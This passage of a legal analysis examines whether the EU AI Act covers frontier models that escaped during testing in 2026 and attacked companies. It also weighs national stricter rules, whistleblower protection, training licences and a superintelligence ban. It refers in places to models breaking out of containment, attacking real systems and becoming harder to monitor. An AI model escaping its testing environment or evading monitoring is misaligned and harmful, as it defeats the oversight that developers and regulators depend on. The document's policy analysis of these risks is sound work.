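If OpenAI made the prototype by further training the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, the two might count as one model under the life-cycle rule in the guidelines, and that model was already on the market. The prototype would be a separate model if it came from its own pre-training run. OpenAI did not disclose which was true in its July announcement. Whether the prototype counts as part of a model already on the market may therefore depend on a training detail that companies usually keep secret, though the Commission can ask for it.

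The same rule stops a developer from avoiding its duties by weakening a released model's safeguards for a test. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer hacking tasks was still at an ordinary stage of that model's development and testing.

### Responses up to December 2026

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it planned to assess each incident separately. Its view of internal use is easy to defend for a released model, or for an unreleased one that supports services in the EU. But if the Commission meant that testing alone could place a model on the market, its view is hard to reconcile with the testing exemption in Article 2(8), because the exemption would then end as soon as testing began.

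Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He asked the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. He said the act would have to change if the exemption covered models that broke out of testing. He argued that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when a company offers it to the public. That is a good reason to amend the act, which is based on market placement, but a weaker reason to read a different test into the current text.

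The European Parliament and Council amended the act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on 8 July, before OpenAI's announcement. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but left paragraphs 1, 6 and 8 as they were. Because the legislature did not have these incidents in mind, leaving those paragraphs unchanged does not show that it decided to exempt escaped models.

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treated whether the act applied to escaped models as an open question. The Commission continued to gather facts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. On 16 November,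 the AI Office gave the forum of outside groups that advises on the act an overview of incidents and the automation of AI research.

The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use all the act's powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about their own models, including how much computing power they use.

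By early December, the Commission had apparently neither published a decision on when internal use counts as placing a model on the market nor proposed to amend the exemptions. Its requests for information may not lead to a decision either, because if a company answers them, the Commission has no reason to rule on whether the company had to.

### A model that the developer later releases in the EU

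Suppose an American developer trains a model well above the act's computing threshold. In March, during a test in Texas, the model escapes and attacks a company in Lyon. The act's requirements depend on what the developer does with the model before and after the attack.

If the developer releases the model in the EU in September, the duties on systemic risk apply from then on. The risk assessment has to cover the model's development, and the attack in March is strong evidence of what the model can do. The developer would have to investigate why the model behaved as it did and reduce the risk of it doing so again for a customer. The AI Office could also ask about the attack, and the Commission could fine the developer for releasing the model without a proper assessment.

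The Commission is much less likely to be able to fine the developer for careless containment in March. The duty to assess risks from development applies only within the scope of the act, and Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing activity before the model reaches the market or enters service. The developer probably had no duty to report the attack in March either, although hiding it after September would be hard to defend.

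Under this rule, the duties would never begin if the attack alarmed the developer into abandoning the release. A model that is too dangerous to sell may therefore face less EU regulation than a safer one that is released.

### A model used internally to build EU services

If the developer never offers the model to customers but uses it to run or improve a chatbot it sells in the EU, the question under recital 97 is whether that internal work is essential to the chatbot service.

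If the model checks every message from European customers before the chatbot answers, the service cannot run normally without it, so the exception for internal processes does not apply. The Commission's guidelines then support treating the model as placed on the market. The developer would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties for the internal model and report an attack like the one in March. The developer could object that no customer receives the model, and the Commission could answer that customers pay for the model's work as part of the service. This kind of internal use also has the clearest connection to the internal market.

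The position is less certain if the model only helped write the chatbot's code. The developer could argue that the process is not essential if its engineers or an older model could have done the same work. The recital does not make clear whether "essential" means that the service could not exist without the internal model, or only that the developer relies on it in practice.

The hardest case is an internal model that trains the chatbot's successor. Pistillo's reading would exclude this product-oriented research from the scientific exemption, but that does not mean the developer has placed the internal model on the market. The successor's risk assessment gives the AI Office some information about the internal model. Under the Code of Practice, the ability to automate AI research counts as a source of systemic risk, and signatories are expected to describe how they use a model to develop others.

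### A model never offered in the EU

Finally, suppose the developer keeps the model in Texas, uses it only for research there, and gives nobody in the EU access to it or its results. It has not placed the model on the EU market or put a system into service in the EU. The attack reached a computer in Lyon, but it does not count as use of a system's output in the EU under the act, because Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union" and nobody intended the attack. In any case, the rule on output applies to AI systems, not to the duties for general-purpose models.

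The current text therefore does not require this developer to assess the model's systemic risks, secure it or report the attack to the AI Office. The recital that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations cannot change this, because a recital cannot replace the conditions in Article 2(1). Other laws, such as those on hacking and compensation, might still apply. If the developer sells a different model in the EU, the AI Office could ask whether the attack revealed a weakness that the two models share.

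The answer becomes less certain if the developer lets a few engineers in Dublin use the research model through an internal tool. Under Pistillo's own-use argument, the developer might then owe the full set of duties. It could avoid that legal risk by blocking the Dublin office's access, but this would not make the model in Texas any less dangerous.

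## A member state that wants stricter rules

A developer may be able to test a dangerous model in Europe without the AI Act requiring it to contain the model properly. A government that found this unacceptable could press for a change to the act, or it could pass a law of its own. Suppose Ireland, where several frontier developers have European offices, drafts a bill with four parts:

- Nobody may offer a frontier model in Ireland until an Irish laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities.
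- Developers that test such models in Ireland must isolate them from outside networks.
- Public bodies may buy AI services only if an independent expert has tested the underlying model.
- Employers may not punish staff who warn the authorities about a dangerous model.

The AI Act very probably rules out the compulsory test before sale but leaves room for much of the rest. The reason is pre-emption, which bars member states from making their own rules on matters that EU rules already cover. The EU and its member states share the power to regulate the single market, but under Article 2(2) TFEU member states may use it only to the extent that the EU has not.

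### Full and minimum harmonisation

Under minimum harmonisation, an EU law sets a standard that national laws may exceed. Under full harmonisation, also called maximum harmonisation, national laws may be neither weaker nor stricter than the EU standard. Member states must then allow every compliant product onto their markets, and national courts must set aside any stricter national rule.

EU laws rarely state which kind they are, so courts have to work it out. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) divides this into two steps. A court first identifies the field the EU law occupies, then decides what power member states still have within it. The answers depend mostly on the law's wording, especially its statement of scope and any clause that permits stricter national rules.

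In the *Philip Morris* case of 2016, tobacco companies challenged a directive with a clause that let member states add their own packaging requirements, such as plain packets. They argued that the clause made the directive unlawful, because a law under Article 114 cannot harmonise a matter and also let states block products that comply. The Court of Justice rejected this argument by reading the clause as covering only those features of packaging that the directive had not harmonised. This reading was possible because the directive's stated aim was to harmonise only "certain aspects" of packaging.

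According to the first recital of the AI Act, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The act authorises a few stricter national laws, for example on remote facial recognition. These exceptions strengthen the case for reading the rest of the act as full harmonisation, which would rule out stricter national laws, because the legislature evidently knew how to allow them when it wanted to.

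Ireland probably could not defend its compulsory test by arguing that the recital mentions AI systems but not models. Article 1 of the act describes its rules on placing general-purpose models on the market as "harmonised rules", and only the Commission enforces them. If Ireland could add its own test, so could 26 other countries, and a company that had built a product on one of these models might be unable to sell it in half of them. Preventing this is the main justification for using Article 114.

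The argument for pre-emption is much weaker for the Irish rule on isolating models during tests. Under a protocol to the treaties, when the EU acts in an area of shared power, it takes over only the elements that its law governs, not the whole area. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, so it is hard to see how the act can govern them. A developer would reply that the recital expressly mentions "development", and that the legislature excluded research to leave it free of regulation. I think Ireland has the better argument, because a recital cannot extend a law to something its articles exclude, but the Court has not decided the point.

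### How much national law the act displaces

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, calls the act a "constitutional oddity" because it displaces national law across nearly the whole field of AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them. For the rest, its main effect is to stop member states from regulating. The article does not object to harmonisation itself, but argues that public debate has focused on the act's detailed requirements and overlooked its real purpose, which is to keep national rules from fragmenting the market.

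Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that it could prevent member states from setting stricter rules. EU product laws do not usually harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements, but the draft covered all AI systems while regulating mainly the high-risk ones. They feared that a member state could no longer limit the carbon emissions of AI systems, and that France might have to stop applying its rules on the transparency of public algorithms. They concluded that the act might "contribute to deregulation more than it raises the regulatory bar".

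The final text partly addresses them. Recital 9 now preserves national laws that limit the use of AI if they fall outside the act's scope or serve other legitimate aims. It gives labour law and the protection of minors as examples, insofar as they are not specific to AI. A French law on open government might qualify. An Irish law against catastrophic AI risk would be less likely to qualify, because it would be specific to AI and would serve health and safety, which are among the act's own aims.

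The complaint is weaker for the most capable models, since the act imposes duties on their providers. It applies better to specialised models such as ESM3, which designs proteins and probably falls outside the rules on general-purpose models. If a developer supplied ESM3 as part of a working AI system, the act might bar Ireland from restricting it while imposing few duties itself. Ireland would have more freedom to restrict ESM3 if the developer published only the model, because the act has no rules for models that are neither general-purpose nor part of a system.

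Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, accepts that the act fully harmonises the duties of providers but argues that some duties of deployers are only a minimum. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private companies must assess how certain high-risk AI systems would affect people's rights before using them. The act does not oblige public bodies to use AI, so they may refuse a system that complies with the act or examine it more thoroughly than Article 27 requires. In his example, a local authority wants to assess a spam filter because it might block emails from people who are suicidal. The act does not require that assessment, but he sees no reason why the act should forbid it.

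He compares such decisions to "selling arrangements", a category from the Court's 1993 judgment in *Keck*. The Court held that rules on how shops sell goods, as opposed to rules on what the goods must be like, do not restrict trade between member states if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. The comparison is a little awkward, because a refusal to buy binds nobody, unlike the laws in *Keck*. He argues more directly that a public body choosing what to use is behaving as a customer. He accepts that the answer could change if a country's public bodies coordinated their refusals in a way that divided the market, or if the state banned a system altogether.

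*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* and Gill-Pedro can both be right, because a state can lose the power to regulate sellers and still choose what it buys. But that choice offers limited protection against catastrophe. Even if every Irish public body refused to buy a model that could help someone make a pathogen, criminals could still subscribe to it.

### Asking the Commission for an exception

A member state that disagrees with a harmonised standard can ask the Commission for permission to depart from it under Article 114(4) to (6) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. The state must notify the Commission of its law and give its reasons. Keeping an existing law is much easier than introducing a new one.

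| | Keeping a law that predates the EU measure (paragraph 4) | Introducing a law afterwards (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted grounds | Major needs listed in Article 36, including public security and human health; the environment; the working environment | The environment or the working environment only |
| New scientific evidence | Not required | Required |
| Problem specific to that state, arising after the EU measure | Not required | Required |

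The drafters evidently distrusted new national laws more than existing ones. A government that already had a stricter rule could at least say that the EU had overridden it, but one that adds a stricter rule later undoes a common standard already in place.

The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the national law. It must check that the law does not discriminate arbitrarily, act as a disguised restriction on trade or obstruct the internal market. If it misses the deadline, the law counts as approved. It may take up to six more months if the case is complex and there is no danger to human health, so it could hardly use the extra time for a law meant to prevent a pandemic. If it approves the national law, it must immediately examine whether to propose changing the EU law.

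### Upper Austria's ban on genetically modified organisms

The northern Austrian region of Upper Austria tried to use the procedure for new laws. In March 2003 Austria notified the Commission of the region's draft ban on genetically modified organisms, according to the Commission's decision in the Lexaris database. A 2001 EU directive already set common rules for releasing such organisms. Enviweb's *EU Court Rejects Austria Attempt for GMO-Free Zone* reports that the ban was to last three years and was the first attempt by a member state to create a legally approved zone free of these organisms. The ban covered modified seeds and plants, and the breeding and release of modified animals for hunting and fishing.

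The European Food Safety Authority examined Austria's material and found no new scientific evidence to justify a ban, according to the environmental news service edie. The Commission refused permission that September, and the ban never took effect. In October 2005 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal.

On appeal, Austria complained that the food safety authority had dealt only marginally with its main concern, whether genetically modified and ordinary crops could coexist. In an extract from the appeal published by Times Higher Education, it added that nobody had examined the evidence in light of the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2007 (C-439/05 P). According to a summary of the outcome by the United Nations' environment programme (UNEP, 2007), the ban did not address a problem specific to the region. The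 food safety authority had found no unusual or unique ecosystems there that needed a separate assessment, and small farms and organic growers exist in many parts of Europe.

Austria had to meet all the conditions in paragraph 5, so failing one was enough to defeat its case. The precautionary principle helped the EU legislature defend its bans on tobacco products, but it could not help Austria, because uncertainty about a danger does not show that the danger is specific to one country.

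After the litigation failed, Parliament and the Council amended the directive in 2015, again under Article 114, to let member states restrict the growing of modified crops on grounds such as land use and farming policy. A similar clause in the AI Act could let member states set stricter rules for frontier models. But crops grow in one place, and the 2015 amendment did not affect trade in approved seeds and products. A clause that let each country block a model sold online would interfere with the market much more directly, and might fail the internal market test.

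### Why a global AI risk fits these conditions badly

Ireland could not use the procedure for existing laws to keep its compulsory test, because it had no such law before the AI Act. It would have to meet the conditions for a new law.

The requirement for new scientific evidence would be the easiest for Ireland to meet. Since 2024, developers and outside testers have published many results on what models can do in biology and cybersecurity, and the escapes of July 2026 showed that models under test can attack real companies. Ireland would still need a scientific analysis of the escapes, since newspaper reports alone would probably not be enough.

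The evidence must also relate to the environment or the working environment. A state can cite public security or human health, the obvious grounds for a law on catastrophic risk, only to keep a law it already had. Ireland could argue that an engineered pathogen might devastate wildlife, or that an uncontrolled model endangers the laboratory's staff. Both arguments cover only a small part of the danger, and the Commission would probably see them as a way around the treaty's wording. If a state raises a specific public health problem, paragraph 8 only requires the Commission to examine whether to propose EU measures.

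Ireland would probably fail, as Upper Austria did, to show that the problem is specific to it, because a model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous in Portugal or Poland. Ireland might point to its concentration of data centres or developers' offices. That could support a narrow rule on a local hazard, such as worker safety at those sites, but not a test for every model sold in the country. Stronger evidence that a risk is global also makes it harder for a government to show that the problem is specific to its country.

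The procedure for existing laws could still matter in future. If Ireland adopted its rule on isolating models now, and the EU later harmonised that subject, Ireland could ask to keep its rule on grounds of public security without having to show new evidence or a problem specific to Ireland. A government that expects the EU to regulate laboratories therefore has a reason to legislate first.

### Emergency measures

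Article 114(10) requires harmonising laws to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets member states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons such as public security or health. The EU must be able to review these measures.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority can investigate an AI system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and can order the company to correct or withdraw it if it breaks the act's rules. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to treat this power as a narrow exception to free movement. The authority would have to prove that its order was necessary and proportionate, and the company could rely on its freedom to conduct a business.

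A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model, but the AI Act does not let the authority withdraw the model itself. If an Irish agency discovered that a model was helping someone plan an attack, it could not use the Act to switch off the model in Ireland and would have to rely on the police, national security powers or the company's cooperation. Paragraph 10 applies only "in appropriate cases", so the missing clause probably does not make the Act invalid, but it is a practical weakness in a law that covers fast-moving dangers.

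### What member states can still regulate

National security is the broadest field left to the member states, but a government must be able to show a genuine threat and cannot relabel an ordinary product rule as a security measure.

Ireland can use criminal law to punish anyone who uses a model to break into computers or make a weapon. It can also punish managers whose recklessness endangers the public, whether they run a chemical plant or an AI laboratory. These laws apply to everyone and do not set conditions for selling AI. A law that made it a crime to sell a model without an Irish test would set such a condition, so the AI Act would displace it even though the penalty is criminal.

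**Public procurement.** The Irish rule for public bodies has a good chance of surviving, because the state may decide what it needs to buy. EU procurement law requires contract conditions to relate to what the state is buying, to be proportionate and to treat bidders from all member states equally. A hospital could demand an independent test of the model behind its diagnostic software, but could not easily demand that the developer abandon an unrelated research project. An identical rule for every public purchase, however trivial, could be challenged as disproportionate and would come close to the coordinated refusals that Gill-Pedro warns about.

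**Matters the act does not cover**

If the reading of Article 2(8) in Ireland's favour is right, member states can set safety rules for research and testing on their own territory. They may also be able to regulate a model that a developer uses only internally, but this depends on when internal use brings a model within the act, which is unsettled. Ordinary laws on compensation, planning and electricity still apply to developers as they do to other companies.

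These national laws must still respect the treaties' rules on free movement. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, a company can challenge even a rule on use if it substantially impedes market access, and the state must then justify it. A state also has less power over online services from elsewhere in the EU. In 2023 the Court held that Austria could not apply a general law on communication platforms to companies established in Ireland, because EU law leaves the regulation of online services mainly to the country where the provider is based. Ireland is therefore better placed than Austria to regulate a developer in Dublin.

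In a recital of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council asked the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent enforcement when they supervise national laws. The request implies that some national laws will continue to apply to AI, but it gives those laws no extra protection.

### Employees' rights

Article 114(2) excludes employees' rights from the EU's power to pass internal market laws, so the EU could not rely on Article 114 alone to give laboratory staff a right to refuse dangerous work.

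Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets member states keep or introduce rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI systems. Cristofolini, writing on labour law, concludes that the act sets only minimum protections for workers, which national laws and collective agreements can improve. But the clause was written for people whose employer uses AI to hire, monitor or dismiss them, and an engineer who thinks her employer's new model is dangerous needs a different kind of protection.

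The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law. The EU based it on more than ten treaty articles, including Article 114 and others covering fields such as transport, public health, the environment and the EU's finances. It also cited an article of the Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy. The EU reasoned that laws in all these fields work better if insiders can safely report violations, so its power to legislate in each field includes a power to protect people who help enforce the rules.

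A critic could object under Article 114(2) that protection from dismissal is plainly a right of employees. The EU can answer that the directive's main aim is enforcement, and that it also protects contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants. The directive cites many other articles, so it does not depend on Article 114 for most of the fields it covers. For breaches of the AI Act, however, the link to market law matters more, so the objection is stronger.

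### How the AI Act protects staff who report dangers

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Protection for people who make these reports began on 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach Article 55.

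The employee can report inside the company, to a public authority, or both. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Going to the press is protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. If the company dismisses or demotes her after a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason.

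Staff can also contact the AI Office directly. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, in any official EU language, from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models. They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox and remain anonymous. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, indicates within fourteen whether the report falls within its powers, and reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are much better suited to reports of a long-running failure to test models properly than to reports of an escape in progress.

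The main gap is that Article 87 covers reports of infringements, but not reports of dangers that break no rule. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks that arise only from internal deployment. If the act imposes no duties on an unreleased model, a report about it may not concern an infringement. An employee who is wrong about the law is still protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and concerned a breach. That belief should be fairly easy to defend as long as even specialists disagree about when the act covers internal models.

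Ireland can close this gap itself, because the directive allows member states to treat whistleblowers more favourably than it requires and to protect reports on matters outside its scope. The Irish bill could protect anyone who reports a serious danger from an AI model, whether or not the developer has released the model or broken any rule. Such a law would not restrict the sale of models, so the AI Act should not prevent it.

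It would do less for the people who know most about these models because, according to Koivula and Koch, the directive protects only people who work in the EU and those abroad with an EU employment contract. An engineer employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract would have to rely on American law, even if the model that worried her was sold in Dublin.

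## A licence for training, a halt to development, and the other treaty articles

The AI Act does not stop a developer from starting to train a more dangerous model, and one member state's law cannot stop the developer from training it elsewhere in the EU. Two possible EU laws would go further. One would require a licence before a very large training run. The other would ban the development of superintelligent AI, as a US bill of September 2026 proposes to do. No EU court has ruled on a law like either of them, so we can only infer from cases about other products whether courts would uphold them.

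### The smoke flavourings ruling

Food manufacturers can flavour ham or crisps with condensed smoke instead of smoking them over a fire. Some of the substances in smoke are toxic, so a 2003 EU regulation banned the sale of smoke flavourings unless they were made from products on an EU list. To get a product listed, a company applied through a national authority and supplied scientific evidence. The European Food Safety Authority had six months to give an opinion, and the Commission then had three months to draft a decision. An authorisation was valid throughout the EU for ten years.

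The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the regulation in *United Kingdom v European Parliament and Council* (2005). It argued that a harmonising law must achieve something the member states could have achieved by all passing the same law at once, and that no state could have created this central procedure. It also complained that a producer could not tell from the regulation whether its flavouring was allowed. It argued that the only suitable legal basis was the treaty's reserve power, now Article 352.

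The Court of Justice disagreed. National rules on authorising these flavourings differed in ways that could hinder trade, which the United Kingdom had not disputed. The legislature could choose how to harmonise them, especially where safety depends on chemical or biological analysis. It could also leave decisions about individual products to a later stage, on two conditions:

1. The law itself must contain the essential elements of the harmonisation.
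2. The procedure must lead to common rules, with detailed provisions for each stage and precise limits on the Commission's powers.

The regulation met the first condition even though its main safety test was broad. A flavouring had to present no risk to health and not mislead consumers. The production rules were more detailed and included a maximum temperature for burning the wood and a ban on treating it with chemicals in the six months before felling.

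The ruling strongly supports requiring a licence to sell a model, if national rules on such models differ or are likely to. It gives less support to requiring one for training. The rules on wood applied well before any sale, but they didn't require anyone to get the Commission's permission to burn wood, and they applied only to producers that wanted to sell their flavourings in the EU.

### What a training licence would have to contain

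Suppose an EU law required developers to get a licence from the Commission before starting any training run in the EU of more than 10^27 floating-point operations. To meet the two conditions, the law would have to set the threshold, list the dangers that the AI Office must assess and specify how developers must protect the model. It would also need deadlines and grounds for refusal. A law that only required the Commission to license "safe" training would probably leave it too much discretion.

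A model does not exist before it is trained, so the AI Office could not examine a sample as the food safety authority could. It would have to judge the training plan, based on the amount of computing power, the training data, results from smaller models and the precautions against theft or escape. It could license the training run in stages, with tests at set points.

A developer would object that testing the finished model is more reliable and less burdensome. To show that the licence was proportionate, the EU would need evidence that some dangers arise during training or soon afterwards, before a test at the point of sale could catch them. Examples include the theft of an unreleased model and the escapes of July 2026.

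### Precedents for regulating research

Parliament and the Council have already used Article 114 to regulate research.

- **Clinical trials.** A 2014 regulation requires permission before anyone tests a medicine on people, even in a university trial with no commercial sponsor. It rests on Article 114 and on the power over medicines in Article 168(4).
- **Animal experiments.** A 2010 directive requires a national authority to approve each research project that uses animals, including basic research. It rests on Article 114 alone. The legislature reasoned that differing national rules could obstruct trade in products whose development involves such experiments.
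- **Cosmetics.** A 2003 directive banned testing cosmetics on animals in the EU, as well as selling cosmetics tested in this way. France asked the Court to annul these provisions. In 2005 the Court dismissed the action because it could not separate them from the rest of the directive, and it did not decide whether the EU had the power to adopt them.

The animal experiments directive most closely resembles a training licence, because a scientist needs approval for an experiment even if no product will result. But these laws are only evidence of what the legislature thought it could do, and the Court has apparently never confirmed that Article 114 covers pure research.

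The EU's first laws on genetically modified organisms suggest the opposite. In 1990 it adopted one directive on work with modified micro-organisms in laboratories and factories, based on the environment article, and another on releasing modified organisms into the environment and selling them, based on the market article. The drafters apparently did not see laboratory containment as mainly a market matter.

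### The arguments for and against using Article 114

The best argument for an EU licence would be that national licences differed. No member state appears to require one for training, so today a court could dismiss the problem as an abstract risk, which was not enough to justify EU legislation in the tobacco advertising case. That would change if France introduced a six-month review and Ireland banned runs above a certain size. The cost of training would then depend on the country, as the cost of making titanium dioxide did when national waste rules differed. If developers moved training between member states to avoid stricter rules, the distortion of competition would be easier to prove.

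Supporters could also point out that computing power is a service that companies trade across borders. If a French developer rented a data centre in Finland, a Finnish licensing law could stop the developer from using it. An EU licence valid in every member state would remove that obstacle, as long as member states could not add licences of their own.

The second argument is that a ban on selling certain models could be circumvented, because a developer could still train one and thieves or a careless employee could then put it on the internet. The Court accepted similar reasoning about smuggling when it upheld limits on cigarettes made for export. The EU would have to show that leaks were a real risk and that a licence would reduce it more than better security would.

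The third argument, that some risks arise before release, is the strongest reason to want a licence but the weakest legal argument for using Article 114. It explains why a check at the point of sale may come too late, but not why the internal market needs a common check on training. Supporters would also have to argue, as the EU did for guns, that governments will accept models from other member states only if they trust how developers make them.

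The main argument against using Article 114 is that a training licence would not make it easier to move products between member states. A model trained under a licence could still face 27 different sets of rules when it was sold. The EU could weaken this objection by putting the licence in the AI Act, next to the common rules on selling models. The firearms ruling lets the EU update a field it has already harmonised, but it would help less than it seems because the AI Act expressly excludes research and testing before release, and the licence would therefore extend the act to a new activity.

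A training licence for commercial models would therefore have a fair chance if several member states had already adopted conflicting rules or were about to. Without such evidence, the EU would be relying on a forecast of national laws that few governments have shown signs of wanting.

A law that required a licence only for models nobody planned to sell would almost certainly be unlawful, but a general licence might lawfully cover some of them, just as the ban on tobacco advertising in the press covered local papers. A developer's intention not to sell is hard to verify, and it can change as soon as the model proves valuable. The licence would still not cover a defence ministry that trained its own model, because national security is excluded.

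### Developers inside and outside the EU

The EU has territorial jurisdiction over training inside its borders. A licence requirement could apply to an American company that rents a data centre in Finland just as it would to a Finnish company, and the authorities could inspect the site.

The EU can make access to its market depend on how a developer trained a model, even if the training took place abroad. In 2024 it used Article 114 together with the trade power in Article 207 to ban products made with forced labour from its market, wherever they were made. It could likewise refuse a model trained without an EU licence or an equivalent check.

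Article 114 gives the EU no power to require a licence from a developer that trains abroad and sells nothing in the EU, because there is no sale to which the EU could attach a condition and no obstacle between member states to remove. Supporters of a worldwide licence might cite a 2017 competition case about the chipmaker Intel, in which the Court accepted that the EU can act against conduct abroad that will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But that doctrine determines how far an existing power reaches and does not create a new one. It would also be hard to argue that the risk of a model in Texas one day escaping is an immediate effect.

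Even where the EU has the power, enforcement may fail. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recalls that Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but anyone could still download the model's weights. The paper recommends imposing duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It does not discuss the legal basis, but such duties would fit Article 114 much better than a licence for training in Texas, because the platforms serve customers across the EU.

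### A ban on developing superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligent system, which the bill defines in two ways:

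- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
- a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity"

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Companies that broke the ban could lose their legal existence, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

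An EU law that copied the first definition would be unclear from the start, because a court could reasonably find that models already on sale meet it. The Court has accepted general definitions in product laws, including for flavoured cigarettes, but definitions must be more precise when a law carries criminal penalties.

The EU would have a much better case for banning the sale of superintelligent systems than for banning their development. A ban on sale would work like a capability threshold, because companies could keep selling less capable models under common rules.

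A ban on development would leave no lawful market for the systems it covers. The ban on snus did much the same, but it replaced national bans that were obstructing an existing trade. Nobody sells a system that can disempower humanity, so if Austria banned developing one and Italy did not, no trade between them would stop. A development ban is therefore closer to the ban on branded ashtrays than to the ban on snus.

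Supporters could argue that the development ban prevents circumvention of a ban on sale. This argument is in one respect stronger than the one about cigarettes, since a superintelligent system might reach the market without anyone smuggling it. But the circumvention exception covers rules that support a market law, and here the development ban would matter far more than the sales ban it supported. A court that examined the law's aim and content would probably conclude that it was about public safety.

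A recent judgment weakens another argument they could make, which is that a catastrophe would destroy the internal market. Poland had challenged seven EU climate laws, claiming that they were mainly about taxes or affected the structure of its energy supply and so needed unanimity. The Court of Justice of the EU dismissed all seven actions on 12 November 2026. It held in *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026) that a law's likely effects are not among the objective factors that determine its legal basis, because any assessment of them is "necessarily speculative". By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would not become a market law just because it might prevent an economic collapse.

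This is consistent with the Court's willingness to accept forecasts about national laws, because those forecasts concern the obstacles that an EU law aims to prevent and so help establish the law's aim.

A pause in training would be somewhat easier to defend than a permanent ban if it had a fixed end and prepared for a common licence, because companies would then be waiting for a lawful market with common rules. The EU would still need the evidence that would justify the licence itself.

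### The alternatives at a glance

In the table, "majority" means a qualified majority in the Council.

| Treaty article | Purpose | Voting rule | Power to harmonise national laws | Best precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 TFEU | Pursuing a treaty aim when no other article gives the power | Unanimity, with Parliament's consent | Yes, unless the treaties exclude it in that field | European cooperative society (2003) |
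| 122(1) TFEU | Responding to serious economic difficulties | Majority, without Parliament | Doubtful beyond temporary measures | Levy on energy companies' surplus profits (2022) |
| 192 TFEU | Protecting the environment, including from risks to human health | Majority with Parliament, but unanimity on some subjects | Yes, though states may be stricter | Laboratory rules for modified micro-organisms (1990) |
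| 196 TFEU | Preparing for and responding to disasters | Majority, with Parliament | No | EU civil protection mechanism (2013) |
| 168(5) TFEU | Protecting health, including against cross-border threats | Majority, with Parliament | No | Rules on cross-border health threats (2022) |
| 83 TFEU | Fighting serious cross-border crime | Majority with Parliament, but unanimity to add a type of crime | Minimum rules only | Directive on attacks against computer systems (2013) |
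| 207 TFEU | Trade with countries outside the EU | Majority, with Parliament | Yes, for external trade | Controls on dual-use exports (2021) |
| 24 to 31 TEU | Foreign and security policy | Usually unanimity | No | Sanctions for cyberattacks (2019) |
| 216 and 218 TFEU | Agreements with other countries | Usually majority, often with Parliament's consent | Depends on the subject | Council of Europe convention on AI (signed 2024) |
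| Euratom Treaty, 31 | Protection against radiation | Majority, with Parliament consulted | Yes | Common radiation safety standards |

### The reserve power in Article 352

Opponents of a wide reading of Article 114 often recommend Article 352 instead, as the United Kingdom did over smoke flavourings. Article 352 gives every government a veto. The German parliament must also pass a law before Germany's representative can agree to most measures under the article, a requirement that goes back to a 2009 judgment of the German Constitutional Court.

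The EU could cite the treaty aims of promoting peace and the well-being of its peoples to justify a halt to development under Article 352 TFEU. But Article 352(3) rules out harmonising national laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation. They exclude it for protecting health, preventing crime and civil protection, which are the most obvious reasons for a halt.

The EU could reply that it was creating a new European system and leaving national laws alone. The Court accepted this argument in 2006 for the European cooperative society, a type of company that exists alongside the national types. The argument might work for an EU body that inspects developers who volunteer. It would be much less convincing for a ban on activities that national law allows.

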